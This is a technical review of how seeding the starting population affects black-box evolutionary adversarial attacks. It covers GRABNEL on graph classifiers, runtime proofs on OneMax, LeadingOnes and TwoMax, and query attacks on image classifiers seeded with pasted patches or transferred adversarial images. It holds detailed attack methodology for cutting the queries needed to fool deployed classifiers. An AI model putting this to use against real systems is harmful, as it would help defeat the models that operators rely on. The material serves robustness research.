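Without a surrogate, each mutant of a bad seed would require a query. GRABNEL scores each mutant with a linear surrogate and sends only the five candidates with the highest expected improvement to the target model. In Wan and colleagues' timings on a desktop computer, converting the candidates into graphs and scoring them took about half a second per search for graphs with 17 and 72 nodes, and 1.5 seconds for one with 1,961 nodes.

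Bad seeds can still waste queries indirectly. GRABNEL sends five candidates regardless of their quality, so if the mutants displace better candidates, the five will be weaker. The random half of the population limits this loss on small graphs. If every seed is useless and the only weak point is a single node, there is a 93% chance on a 39-node graph that at least one of the 50 random flips touches that node. Evolution can then explore the other pairs that include it. On a 509-node graph, the chance is only 18%.

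The size of the graph also determines how much the starting population can matter. The table applies the paper's settings to a graph of average size from each of its four main datasets. IMDB-M contains networks of actors who appeared together, COLLAB contains networks of scientific co-authors, and REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains online discussions. For REDDIT-MULTI-5K, Wan and colleagues set the flip limit at 3% of the number of edges.

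| Dataset | Average nodes | Possible flips | Flips allowed | Share of possible flips that 500 surrogate evaluations could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 13 | 78 | 5 | all |
| PROTEINS | 39 | 741 | 45 | 67% |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | about 2,700 | 166 | 18% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 509 | about 129,000 | 17 | 0.4% |

On IMDB-M, the search can evaluate nearly every flip from any starting point, so the warm start can contribute almost nothing. On PROTEINS, scoring all 741 flips would take only 1.5 times as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm is allowed. The search has to leave most flips unexamined only on the larger graphs, where a good starting population could make a real difference.

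Not every recent graph attack has this protection. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) describes an evolutionary attack on classifiers that process graphs with the help of a language model. The attack adds new nodes with text attached. It queries the target model directly throughout the search, and the paper reports that this took less computation than attacks based on surrogates. An attack of this kind would waste queries to the target if it started from a bad seed.

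### Results and ablations

Wan and colleagues compared GRABNEL with random flips and with an earlier genetic attack that queries the target model directly. Both alternatives use the full number of flips from the start instead of adding them one at a time. The target models were a graph convolutional network (GCN), a graph isomorphism network (GIN) and a Graph U-Net, all common designs. The table gives the percentage of test graphs that each model still classified correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

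| Dataset and target model | No attack | Random flips | Direct genetic attack | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M, GCN | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| PROTEINS, GCN | 71.7 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
| PROTEINS, Graph U-Net | 79.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 58.8 |
| COLLAB, GCN | 79.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 | 35.4 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K, GIN | 48.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 29.3 |

GRABNEL also did about as well as a simple attack with access to the model's gradients. That attack left the GCN with 36.7% accuracy on COLLAB and 50.6% on PROTEINS. It beat GRABNEL on IMDB-M, leaving 39.3% accuracy.

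These comparisons change several things at once. The most informative ablation is a sequential random search, which keeps the stages but picks each stage's candidates at random. Wan and colleagues ran it on PROTEINS at the usual flip limit and at two stricter ones. All results below are for the GCN.

| Dataset | Flip limit | Flips allowed at average size | Accuracy after GRABNEL | Accuracy after sequential random search |
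|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | $0.03n^2$ | 45 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| PROTEINS | $0.003n^2$ | 4 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| PROTEINS | $0.001n^2$ | 1 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| IMDB-M | $0.03n^2$ | 5 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| COLLAB | $0.03n^2$ | 166 | 35.4 | 49.8 |

At the usual limit on PROTEINS, random choice did as well as the full combination of surrogate, expected improvement and genetic algorithm. The limit is very lenient, since 45 flips could change more than half of the 73 edges in an average PROTEINS graph. Wan and colleagues suggest that with so many flips allowed, the search space contains many adversarial graphs, so the choice of search algorithm matters less.

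This effect can be strong. Suppose a stage has 40 queries to find one successful flip among 741 possible flips. If 40 of the flips would succeed, 40 random queries find at least one 90% of the time, so a clever search can do only a little better. If only two would succeed, random queries find one about 10% of the time.

The results at the stricter limits fit this account. With about one flip allowed, GRABNEL lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points and the random version by 11, so GRABNEL fooled the model on about 1.7 times as many graphs. With about four flips, the ratio was 1.14. Wan and colleagues report no spread for these two limits. At the usual limit, the standard deviations over three trials were 2.5 and 1.5 points on PROTEINS, and 9.3 and 6.8 points on COLLAB. The 14-point gap on COLLAB is large, but this spread makes it less certain.

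The lenient limit can also hide differences in efficiency. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of about 75 patches, with edges weighted by the distances between patches. The attack swaps the weights of two edges that share a node, instead of adding or removing edges. Both GRABNEL and the sequential random search succeeded on every graph, but GRABNEL needed 1.84 swaps on average and the random search needed 2.54. Each extra swap requires another stage of queries, so the random search was also slower.

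Choosing the flips in stages helps even apart from the surrogate. Another variant of GRABNEL kept the surrogate but chose all the flips at once. It did better than random flips but worse than the full method on both PROTEINS and MNIST-75sp. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a different task, in which the model labels every node of one big graph and the attack tries to make many of those labels wrong. On a large citation network, its genetic attack reduced accuracy to 63.5% when it attacked all the nodes together, and to 47.6% when it attacked them in groups and carried the changes from each group into the next. Attacking in groups did not help on a small network.

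None of the ablations isolates the warm start. The sequential random search removes the surrogate, expected improvement, the genetic algorithm and the warm start together, while the all-at-once variant removes the stages. Isolating the warm start would take a variant that fills the starting population with 100 random flips and keeps everything else the same. Judging by the sizes of the graphs, most of GRABNEL's advantage over random choice on IMDB-M and PROTEINS probably comes from the surrogate's ranking, because the genetic algorithm can examine most of the flips wherever it starts. The warm start may have contributed more on COLLAB. It would probably help most on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, but the paper gives no result for the sequential random search there. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues have published their code, so running the missing comparison would mainly require changing how the population starts.

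### Do strong flips share end nodes?

Without that comparison, the case for the warm start depends on whether the smoothness assumption is true. Wan and colleagues found that the flipped edges in successful adversarial graphs clustered, with many sharing end nodes or lying close together. In a separate experiment on PROTEINS, they allowed new edges only between nodes at most two steps apart, and the attack did no worse.

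The second result supports the smoothness assumption less than it appears to. The two-step limit restricts the distance between the ends of each new edge, whereas the assumption is about two different flips that share an end. An attack could therefore obey the limit and still scatter its edges across the whole graph. Wan and colleagues also ran this experiment at the lenient flip limit, where successful attacks are so plentiful that excluding many of them may make no difference.

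The clusters need to be compared with chance. Among four random flips on a 39-node graph, at least two share an end node 48% of the time. With 45 flips on 39 nodes, some flips must share a node. Wan and colleagues describe their analysis as qualitative and illustrate it with drawings of example graphs. They don't report how much clustering random flips would produce.

The search also favoured shared end nodes, so its results cannot be independent evidence that such flips are strong. How far this bias explains the clusters depends on which stages the seeds come from. In the main text, they come only from the current stage, so a new stage would not start near the flips of earlier stages. The mutation could then exaggerate a cluster around a weak node, but it would be unlikely to create one where the model has no weak node. The appendix describes the seeds only as the earlier graphs with the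 highest scores. If those include graphs from previous stages, the search would return to the same nodes whether or not they were still the best place to look.

Better support comes from an attack that had no such mutation. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, studied filters that combine the values at neighbouring nodes, a basic component of many graph classifiers. (Kenlay and Dong are also among the developers of GRABNEL.) They proved an upper limit on how much a filter's output can change when someone edits the graph. It is simplest for rewirings that leave every node with the same number of edges. The limit is then proportional to

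$$\max_u \frac{2r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\,\delta_u}}$$

where $r_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest number of edges at any of its neighbours. If every node has three edges, rewirings that never involve the same node twice give a value of 2/3, however many there are. Two rewirings at one node double it to 4/3. The output is therefore safest when the changes are spread out and involve nodes with many edges.

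An upper limit shows which changes must be harmless but not whether the others do harm, so Kenlay and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack. On graphs in which every node had three edges, the attack tended to add edges next to each other, whereas a strategy designed to do as little damage as possible spread them out. The attack had no built-in preference for shared nodes, so this result is evidence for clustering. But it comes from one fixed filter on artificial graphs, and the task was removing noise from a signal, not classification.

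The formula also suggests why the smoothness assumption might hold. If a node with few edges is a weak point, many of the flips that touch it will have a large effect, and those flips all share an end node. Wan and colleagues saw signs of this in their attack on a fake-news detector, where successful attacks almost never attached new accounts to the original tweet and instead attached them to accounts at the edge of the discussion. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) is consistent with this idea. Its attack uses the model's internals to find influential nodes, and changing those nodes' features beat the other methods by a wide margin on every dataset tested.

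But clusters can have other causes. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) examines an attack that corrupts a graph before a model trains on it, and finds that the attack disproportionately flips edges near the training nodes. This is probably because the model gets its labels from those nodes, so the clusters would reflect the structure of the task more than any general weakness of neighbouring edges.

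### Later evidence from node classification

The 2025 attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues is a useful test because its genetic algorithm starts from random flips. Its changes were more spread out than those of the leading gradient attack, and they did more damage. On the CoraML citation network, with flips equal to 10% of the edges at the attacked nodes, a GCN's accuracy fell to 42.0% under the genetic attack and 58.5% under the gradient attack. This does not contradict the findings on graph classifiers, because an attack on hundreds of nodes at once has to spread its flips to reach them all.

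Akhondzadeh and colleagues did find an advantage in choosing where to mutate. They required every new flip to touch a node under attack, and stopped mutating around nodes that were already misclassified. With the same 10% limit, this lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 42.0%. In their task, the attacker knows in advance which nodes matter. But a graph classifier gives one label to the whole graph, so the attacker has to discover the weak nodes through queries, and GRABNEL's seeds are one way to do this.

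The same researchers also looked at pairs of flips that share a node. Around every node of CoraML, they found cases in which each flip alone moved the score in one direction but both together moved it in the other. This is a problem for attacks that cluster flips, but not for GRABNEL's starting population. That population relies on the smoothness assumption that if flipping $(u,v)$ is good, flipping $(u,s)$ instead is probably good too, which does not imply that flipping both is better still. The finding does matter for Wan and colleagues' suggestion that future attacks concentrate on the regions around flips already made, because the success of such attacks depends on how flips combine. GRABNEL partly avoids the problem because each new stage queries the target model with the earlier flips in place, and so measures their combined effect.

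Finally, the two attacks have very different query budgets. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a population of 1,024 for 500 generations, or about 512,000 candidate evaluations on the target model, and they acknowledge that so many may be unrealistic for some attackers. GRABNEL is limited to 1,800 queries for an average PROTEINS graph. A random start that succeeds with hundreds of times more evaluations is weak evidence that one would be good enough for GRABNEL.

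### A controlled comparison outside graphs

The closest test to the missing ablation comes from a study of continuous problems. In *Unleashing the Potential of Acquisition Functions in High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared starting points for searching a surrogate. They used mathematical test functions and robot-control tasks with 14 to 300 variables, and ran every experiment 50 times. One version of their method started from random points, while others started from points that an evolutionary algorithm had generated from past queries. All versions used the same surrogate and the same rule for ranking candidates.

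Starts based on past queries did better in most cases. On one 100-variable function with a minimum of zero, combining two evolutionary starts with a random one reached a value below 0.5 after 5,000 queries, while the random start alone reached about 6. The random start tended to find candidates that scored lower under the ranking rule and had more uncertain surrogate predictions, so the search used too many queries on unexplored regions. Increasing the number of random starting points from 10 to 1,000 did not produce better candidates.

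This supports GRABNEL's design for large graphs more than for small ones. Zhao and colleagues saw the clearest advantage on functions with 100 or 300 variables, where a search can cover only a tiny part of the space. A stage of GRABNEL on a 39-node graph has 741 options. The random start also did about as well early in the search, before the surrogate had accumulated many local optima. GRABNEL keeps its old scores from stage to stage but chooses new seeds in each stage, after at most 35 queries, so it may often be in a similar early phase.

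Zhao and colleagues also tested a narrower warm start, which scattered its starting points around the single best point so far. It performed well on one function with 100 variables but much worse on a robot-pushing task with 14, because the search stayed too close to points it had already evaluated. GRABNEL's three seeds and 50 random flips should reduce that risk. But the random flips may matter less than the variety of seeds. When Zhao and colleagues removed the random start from their combined method and kept the two evolutionary starts, performance stayed about the same on every problem.

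## Bit strings: what can be proved about starting from a good solution

For strings of zeros and ones, researchers can calculate how many queries a warm start saves. Runtime analysis, a branch of the theory of evolutionary algorithms, derives the expected number of queries a search needs to reach its goal. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every scoring function, so each proof concerns a particular function or family of functions. A proof about one function can refute a general claim, such as that starting close to the best input always saves time, but it does not show how often the landscapes of real attacks resemble that function.

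### OneMax: the last bits take most of the queries

OneMax scores a string by the number of ones in it or, equivalently, by the number of bits that match a hidden target string. Locality is perfect, because flipping one bit changes the score by exactly one. A higher-scoring string is also always closer to the optimum, as *Maximizing Drift is Not Optimal for Solving OneMax* (2019) points out. For 10,000 bits, the autocorrelation under single flips is 0.9998 and the fitness-distance correlation is −1. If starting from a good solution helps on any problem, it should therefore help on OneMax.

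The simplest evolutionary search is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA, which keeps a single candidate. At each step it copies the candidate, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the string, and queries the copy's score. The copy replaces the original if it scores at least as well.

Suppose that $d$ bits are still wrong. The usual way to improve is to flip one of them and nothing else, which has a probability of about $d/(en)$, so the average wait is about $en/d$ queries. For 10,000 bits this is 272 queries when 100 bits are wrong, but 27,183 when only one is. Adding up the waits from $D$ wrong bits down to the last one gives

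$$en\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1D\right)\approx en\,(\ln D+0.58)$$

From a random start, the largest term in the expected time is $en\ln n$. Starting with only $\sqrt n$ wrong bits halves this term, because $\ln\sqrt n=\frac12\ln n$. Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr (2020) write in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution* that such a halving is interesting in practice, but that assuming such a good start is very optimistic.

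For 10,000 bits and a seed with 100 wrong, the largest terms are about 250,000 queries for a random start and 125,000 for the seed, but the smaller terms still matter at this size. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) quotes a more exact formula, which gives 231,000 for the random start. The sum above gives 141,000 for the seed, or 39% fewer queries. A random string has about 5,000 wrong bits, so the search corrects the first 4,900 in 90,000 queries and needs another 141,000 for the last 100. For a million bits, a seed that is 99% correct reduces the queries by only about 25%.

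### When any success is enough

These figures assume that the search must find the one best string, but an attacker can usually stop at the first input that makes the target model fail. For such goals, *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies the expected time to reach a chosen score and shows that many existing proofs yield it with little extra work.

The table applies the waiting times above to 10,000-bit strings, counting any string with few enough wrong bits as a success.

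| Wrong bits allowed | Queries from a random start | Queries from a seed with 100 wrong bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 109,000 | 19,000 | 83% |
| 10 | 152,000 | 61,000 | 60% |
| 0 | 231,000 | 141,000 | 39% |

In every row, the warm start saves about 90,000 queries, which is the number a random start needs to reach the seed's level. This is a large share of the total when success lies just beyond the seed, and a smaller share when the search must continue to the optimum. The result that a good start only halves the time is therefore too pessimistic for most attacks, but it is relevant when an attacker wants the strongest possible attack or the smallest possible change to the input.

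### How far to mutate a good seed

The best number of bits to flip also depends on how good the seed is. In a random string half the bits are wrong, so flipping either one bit or three improves the score half the time, but flipping three gains more on average. In a seed with 100 wrong bits out of 10,000, flipping one bit improves the score 1% of the time. Flipping three improves it only if at least two of them were wrong, which happens 0.03% of the time. A tester who chose the mutation rate for random starts could therefore use most queries on mutations that make a good seed worse.

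A more elaborate search, the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm, flips many bits and then undoes most of the damage. Each round has two halves:

1. The algorithm draws a number that averages λ and makes λ mutants of the current string, each with that many random bits flipped. It keeps the best mutant, even if this scores worse than the current string.
2. It makes λ children by crossing the best mutant with the current string. Each bit comes from the mutant with probability 1/λ and from the current string otherwise. The best child replaces the current string if it scores at least as well.

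Suppose the seed has 100 wrong bits, λ = 10, and the number of bits to flip in each mutant is also drawn as 10. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the ten mutants corrects a wrong bit. A mutant that corrects one bit and damages nine loses eight points, while one that corrects none loses ten, so the algorithm can tell them apart. Each child then has a 3.9% chance of inheriting the correction and none of the damage, so at least one of ten children does so 33% of the time. The round succeeds about 21% of the time and uses 20 queries, so the algorithm gains a bit for roughly every 100 queries, compared with 272 for the (1+1) EA.

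The advantage grows as the string improves. When one bit is wrong, λ = 100 finds it in about 1,000 queries, compared with 6,000 for λ = 10 and 27,000 for the (1+1) EA. But λ = 100 would be wasteful at the start, because a single round takes 200 queries. Antipov and colleagues derive the best fixed value for a search that starts with $D$ wrong bits, up to a constant factor:

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{n\ln D}{D}}$$

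For 10,000 bits this is about 4 from a random start, 21 from a seed with 100 wrong bits, and 48 from a seed with 10. Better seeds therefore require more flips in the first half of the round, but not longer steps overall, because a child inherits on average only about one of the mutant's changes.

Testers rarely know how far a seed is from the optimum, so they can't calculate this value. One solution is to adjust λ during the search. The self-adjusting version multiplies λ by a constant after each failed round and divides it by the fourth power of that constant after each success, which keeps λ steady when one round in five succeeds. Antipov and colleagues prove that this version needs at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{nD}$ queries when it starts with $D$ wrong bits. Starting with 100 wrong bits instead of 5,000 divides this bound by about seven, but divides the (1+1) EA's expected time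 by only 1.6.

The other solution is to draw λ at random in every round from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which small values are common but large ones still occur. Antipov and colleagues recommend choosing each value with probability proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, up to a limit of $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 bits, 61% of rounds would use λ = 1 and about 6% would use 10 or more. The proven bound for this method is worse than the self-adjusting one by a factor of $\log n$.

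In experiments on strings of up to four million bits, the self-adjusting version clearly performed best. But OneMax suits it unusually well. On a logic problem where the score was a poorer guide to distance, earlier researchers had to cap λ to make self-adjustment work well, while the heavy-tailed version was efficient without a cap. The likely reason is that self-adjustment raises λ after every failure, so on a misleading landscape each round uses more and more evaluations. Attack scores are seldom as good a guide to distance as OneMax, which favours the heavy-tailed version or a cap. Both versions also have to identify the one mutant that did slightly less damage than the rest, which would be hard with noisy scores and usually impossible when the target model returns only a label.

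Antipov and Doerr (2026), in *When Switching Algorithms Helps*, combine the two searches. The (1+1) EA needs fewer queries to make progress far from the optimum, so they run it first and use its result as the seed for the genetic algorithm. They switch when the (1+1) EA has failed to find an improvement many times in a row. With a fixed λ of order $\log n$, the combination needs $O(n\log\log n)$ queries from a random start, which for long strings is fewer than either search needs alone with its best fixed settings. An attack that succeeds well before the optimum might never reach the point where switching helps.

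Even the best of these searches use a seed inefficiently. There are about $10^{242}$ ways to choose which 100 of 10,000 bits are wrong, and each query returns one of at most 10,001 scores. Identifying the wrong bits therefore takes at least about 60 queries, and Antipov and colleagues note that a strategy based on random strings achieves this order of magnitude. The strategy relies on the score being an exact count of correct bits, which makes it possible to work out which strings fit all the scores. An attacker has no such exact rule but can use a surrogate to try to learn an approximate one.

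### LeadingOnes: losing a good start

LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. With a hidden target, the score is the number of correct bits before the first error. Bits after that error have no effect on the score until the search corrects it. A string can therefore be one flip from the optimum and still score close to zero.

*Fast Re-Optimization via Structural Diversity* (Doerr, Doerr and Neumann, 2019) used this function to study re-optimisation, in which a problem changes slightly and the search restarts from the old solution. Suppose a search has found a 100-bit target, and the target's tenth bit then changes. The old solution now scores 9, although 99 of its bits are still right.

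The (1+1) EA accepts any mutation that leaves the first nine bits alone. Each accepted mutation has a 1% chance of flipping the tenth bit, so the correction takes 100 accepted mutations on average. Meanwhile, the mutations also flip later bits, and nothing in the score opposes this. After $t$ accepted mutations, the chance that a given later bit differs from its original value is

$$\frac12-\frac12\left(1-\frac2n\right)^t$$

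which is 43% for $t=100$. About 39 of the 90 later bits will then be wrong, and the search has to correct them one after another. Doerr and colleagues prove that the expected time from a random neighbour of the optimum is still at least proportional to $n^2$, as it is from a random string. For 100 bits, the random start takes about 8,600 queries.

Their remedy is to keep the old solution permanently, along with the best string found at each distance from it up to a limit $\gamma$. Half the time the search mutates the current best string, and otherwise it mutates one of the stored strings, so it can return to the old solution however low that scores. If the new optimum is $\delta$ flips away and $\gamma$ is at least $\delta-1$, the expected time is at most $2e(\gamma+1)\delta n$. In the example, with $\gamma=1$, this bound is about 1,090 queries. A large $\gamma$ spreads the search over more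 stored strings, but if $\gamma$ is so small that the optimum is at distance $\gamma+2$ or more, the time can become quadratic again.

An attack would have this structure if an input had to pass a series of filters and its score was the number it passed before the first block. A change to an early filter could then give an old attack a very low score even though most of it still worked. A search that ranked its seeds only by their new scores might discard the best one.

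A search can also stay near an old solution for too long. Bulanova, Buzdalova and Doerr (2022), in *Fast Re-Optimization of LeadingOnes with Frequent Changes*, changed several bits of the target at regular intervals. The method with stored strings led just after each change, but the (1+1) EA later caught up and sometimes overtook it. Bulanova and colleagues therefore made the search choose the current best string increasingly often as time passed, and this version beat both others on 100 bits, though only barely when ten bits changed at a time. The better choice between the original two methods also depended on the score required. With five changed bits every 6,000 queries, the method with stored strings reached the optimum more often, but the (1+1) EA more often reached scores up to 95, so it would have suited an attacker who needed only a score of 90.

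### Nearly perfect scores far from a solution

On LeadingOnes, the old solution is close to the optimum but scores badly. In graph colouring with two colours, where the task is to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour, an old solution can score well but be far from the optimum. If two chains of three nodes, each coloured red, blue, red, are joined end to end by an edge, the combined chain has one conflict, between the two reds in the middle, but removing it requires recolouring three of the six nodes. Recolouring one of the two nodes in conflict moves the conflict along the chain, so the search stays on a plateau, with one conflict, until the conflict reaches an end and can be removed.

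In *Time Complexity Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics for the Dynamic Graph Coloring* (2021), Bossek, Neumann and colleagues prove that the (1+1) EA can need time proportional to $n^3$ on such a chain after one edge is added. This is no better than the known bound for a random start. On binary trees, their bound for starting from the old colouring is slightly worse than the one for starting from scratch. These are worst cases, and re-optimisation was faster in most of the settings they studied.

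Changing the mutation helped more than changing the start. A mutation that swaps two colours throughout a connected region solves the chain in time proportional to $n$. On some star-shaped graphs, however, the same mutation needs exponential time after one edge is added, while the (1+1) EA solves them quickly. Concentrating mutations on the part of the graph that had changed usually sped up the search, but the exponential cases still took exponential time.

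### A trap for warm starts

A warm start can also mean that the search practically never solves a problem it would solve half the time from random starts. One example is a version of TwoMax, a standard test function with two hills. It scores each of the same six-pixel patterns by its number of + signs or its number of − signs, whichever is larger, except that the all-plus pattern scores 7 instead of 6. Only a score of 7 counts as success.

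Suppose the all-minus pattern succeeded on an earlier problem, and the seed is a mutation of it with one + and five −. The seed scores 5, well above the average of 3.9 for random patterns. But a search that flips one pixel at a time and never accepts a lower score can climb from this seed only to the all-minus pattern, which scores 6. The search gets stuck there because all the neighbouring patterns score 5. A random start is equally likely to climb either hill, so it succeeds half the time.

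The (1+1) EA can jump between the hills by flipping every bit at once, but for 20 bits the chance of this is about one in $10^{26}$ per query. The chance that ten independent random starts all climb the wrong hill is about one in a thousand. Antipov and colleagues warn of the danger of starting on the wrong hill when seeds come from an earlier hill-climbing search, since such a search tends to stop at local optima.

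A larger population does not automatically help. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys proofs about TwoMax, a function with two equally high peaks, where the goal is to find both. If each new child replaces the worst member of a moderately sized population, descendants of solutions on one hill usually take over before the search reaches the other peak. Banning duplicates does not prevent this, because the population fills up with near-copies. Deterministic crowding prevents it by letting each child compete only with its own parent. Every member then climbs its own hill, and ten random starts find both peaks with a probability of at least 99.8%.

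Crowding cannot help if all the starting candidates are mutations of one seed on the wrong hill. Adding five random candidates would give the search a 97% chance of starting with at least one on the right hill, but they can help only if they survive. In the six-pixel example they would typically score 3 or 4 against the seed's 5, so a rule that always removes the worst member would tend to delete them first. A search that mixes seeds with random candidates therefore has to protect the random ones from competition with the seeds until they have had time to improve.

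## Image classifiers: starting from earlier or borrowed adversarial images

Proofs about warm starts cover only simple scoring functions, but for image classifiers, several experiments have changed an attack's starting point and little else. A search can visit only a tiny part of the space of possible images, because a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, and attackers can typically change each by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and current attacks need fewer queries, so their query totals matter less than the difference between two starts in the same experiment.

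### Why nearby images tend to have similar scores

A neural network's output usually changes gradually as an image's pixels change. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, compared the gradient's direction at each step of an attack with its direction one step earlier. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the cosine similarity between the two was typically about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. So neighbouring images have similar gradients as well as similar outputs, and a change that helped at one step will probably help again at the next.

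This similarity saves queries. A standard attack needed an average of 1,735 queries on the images it could solve. On those same images, carrying the previous gradient estimate into each new step reduced the average to 1,214. Also using the similarity between gradients at neighbouring pixels reduced it to 703.

The direction need not be accurate either. In another test, Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly, chose the rest at random, and took a single step. About 60% of the signs were then correct, and the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. A seed can therefore be useful even if its direction is wrong for many pixels.

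Adversarial images also occupy regions that extend in many directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the perpendicular directions in which a small step fools a model. Their method treats the model's error as a straight slope near the original image. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the steepest possible rise is enough to fool the model, the number of perpendicular directions that achieve it is

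$$k=\min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor,\,d\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. If 15% of the steepest rise is enough, there are 44 such directions.

For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 adversarial directions per image, 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks, which are more common for images, they found only 15 directions, two of which also fooled a second network. Random combinations still fooled the two networks 80% and 63% of the time. The convolutional result is the better guide to photographs, and it suggests that the adversarial region two models share is much narrower.

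Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' class boundaries are. In an adversarial direction, the first model's boundary was 1.64 from the original digit on average, and the two models' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. An image that barely fools the first model may therefore narrowly fail to fool the second, which would make it a good seed. But transfer is not guaranteed, since the same researchers built a modified set of digits on which adversarial images did not transfer between two kinds of model.

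One finding seems to conflict with this picture. Suya and colleagues found that the gradients of their local models were almost perpendicular to those of the target. They suggest that gradients are noisy and change sharply with small changes to the image. Two models could then have boundaries in similar places but different gradients at any given point. If so, a borrowed image helps because of its position, and the search still has to use queries to estimate the target's gradient.

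### Random noise around the original

Alzantot and colleagues started their evolutionary attack, GenAttack, from uniform random noise around the original image. The attack needed a median of 11,081 queries to make an ImageNet classifier output a chosen class, compared with 996 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 804 for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) used normally distributed noise instead, and varied its strength and the number and size of the noisy spots so that the first candidates would differ. The attack first succeeded after an average of 94 queries on MNIST, 78 on CIFAR-10, and 471 to 536 on three ImageNet models. These figures are lower than GenAttack's partly because any wrong class counted as a success. When the attack had to produce a chosen class on ImageNet, its success rate fell from 95–98% to 80–84%.

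Neither study compared different starting points, so it is unclear whether the extra variety in *POBA-GA* helped. The paper also describes its starting population inconsistently. In one passage, the population includes images from attacks with full access to a model, but the algorithm uses only random noise.

Random noise adds variety but probably does little to bring the search closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues found that class boundaries are further away in random directions than in the direction of an image from another class, and much further than in adversarial directions. This is a reason to expect better results when the starting image already contains something of another class.

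### Pasting in part of another image

*Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) tests such a start on an attack that uses only the label the target model outputs. The attack starts with an image that the model already assigns to the desired class, then moves it towards the original photograph while keeping that class. Earlier versions started with the complete image of the desired class that was most similar to the original. To get a photograph of a water bottle classified as a lion, for example, they would start from a photograph of a lion.

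Diehl and colleagues instead pasted only the important part of the lion into the photograph of the bottle. They used a second model to find the pixels that mattered most for the class, and smoothed the result into a patch. They made 50 candidates with patches of random size and position, ranked them by distance to the original, and tried them in order until the target model classified one as a lion. This usually took no more than ten queries.

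The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it brought the adversarial image within a set distance of the original. The query counts include the queries used to find the starting image.

| Attack | Start | Success within 500 queries | Success within 15,000 queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier settings | Closest complete image | 4% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Earlier settings | Pasted patch | 29% | 90% | 1,541 |
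| Retuned settings | Pasted patch | 32% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's headline figure of 81% fewer queries combines the new start with retuned settings. The new start alone reduces queries by 72%. That second figure comes close to isolating the effect of the start, but Diehl and colleagues also mention switching off a component that used information from a second model, and they do not make clear whether the first run lacked it too.

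The pasted start might help because it is closer to the original than a complete lion is, and because it leaves most pixels unchanged, so the attack can concentrate on the patch. The experiment does not separate these effects. Part of the gain also reflects a weak definition of success, because some pasted images were within the distance limit from the beginning, including one that took a single query, and Diehl and colleagues argue that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial.

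### Adversarial images made on other models

Suya and colleagues ran the clearest test of borrowed starting images. They started query attacks from adversarial images that had been made on local models and had failed against the target. They used two query attacks, NES and AutoZOOM, which both estimate gradients. NES is closer to evolutionary search because it queries noisy copies of the current image and moves towards those that score well.

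Besides overall averages, the researchers reported averages that leave out the images on which the seed succeeded at once.

| Images | Query attack | Queries per success, from the original | Queries per success, from the failed seed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 3,248 | 770 | 76% |
| MNIST | NES | 8,254 | 3,376 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 2,143 | 781 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,632 | 934 | 43% |
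| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 45,166 | 31,174 | 31% |
| ImageNet | NES | 19,030 | 14,939 | 21% |

Seeds that fail at first are still useful starting points. The saving was smallest on ImageNet, where the seeds also transferred least often (3.4% succeeded immediately, versus about 63% on the smaller datasets). The 78% saving in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* is larger, but that figure may include seeds that succeeded immediately.

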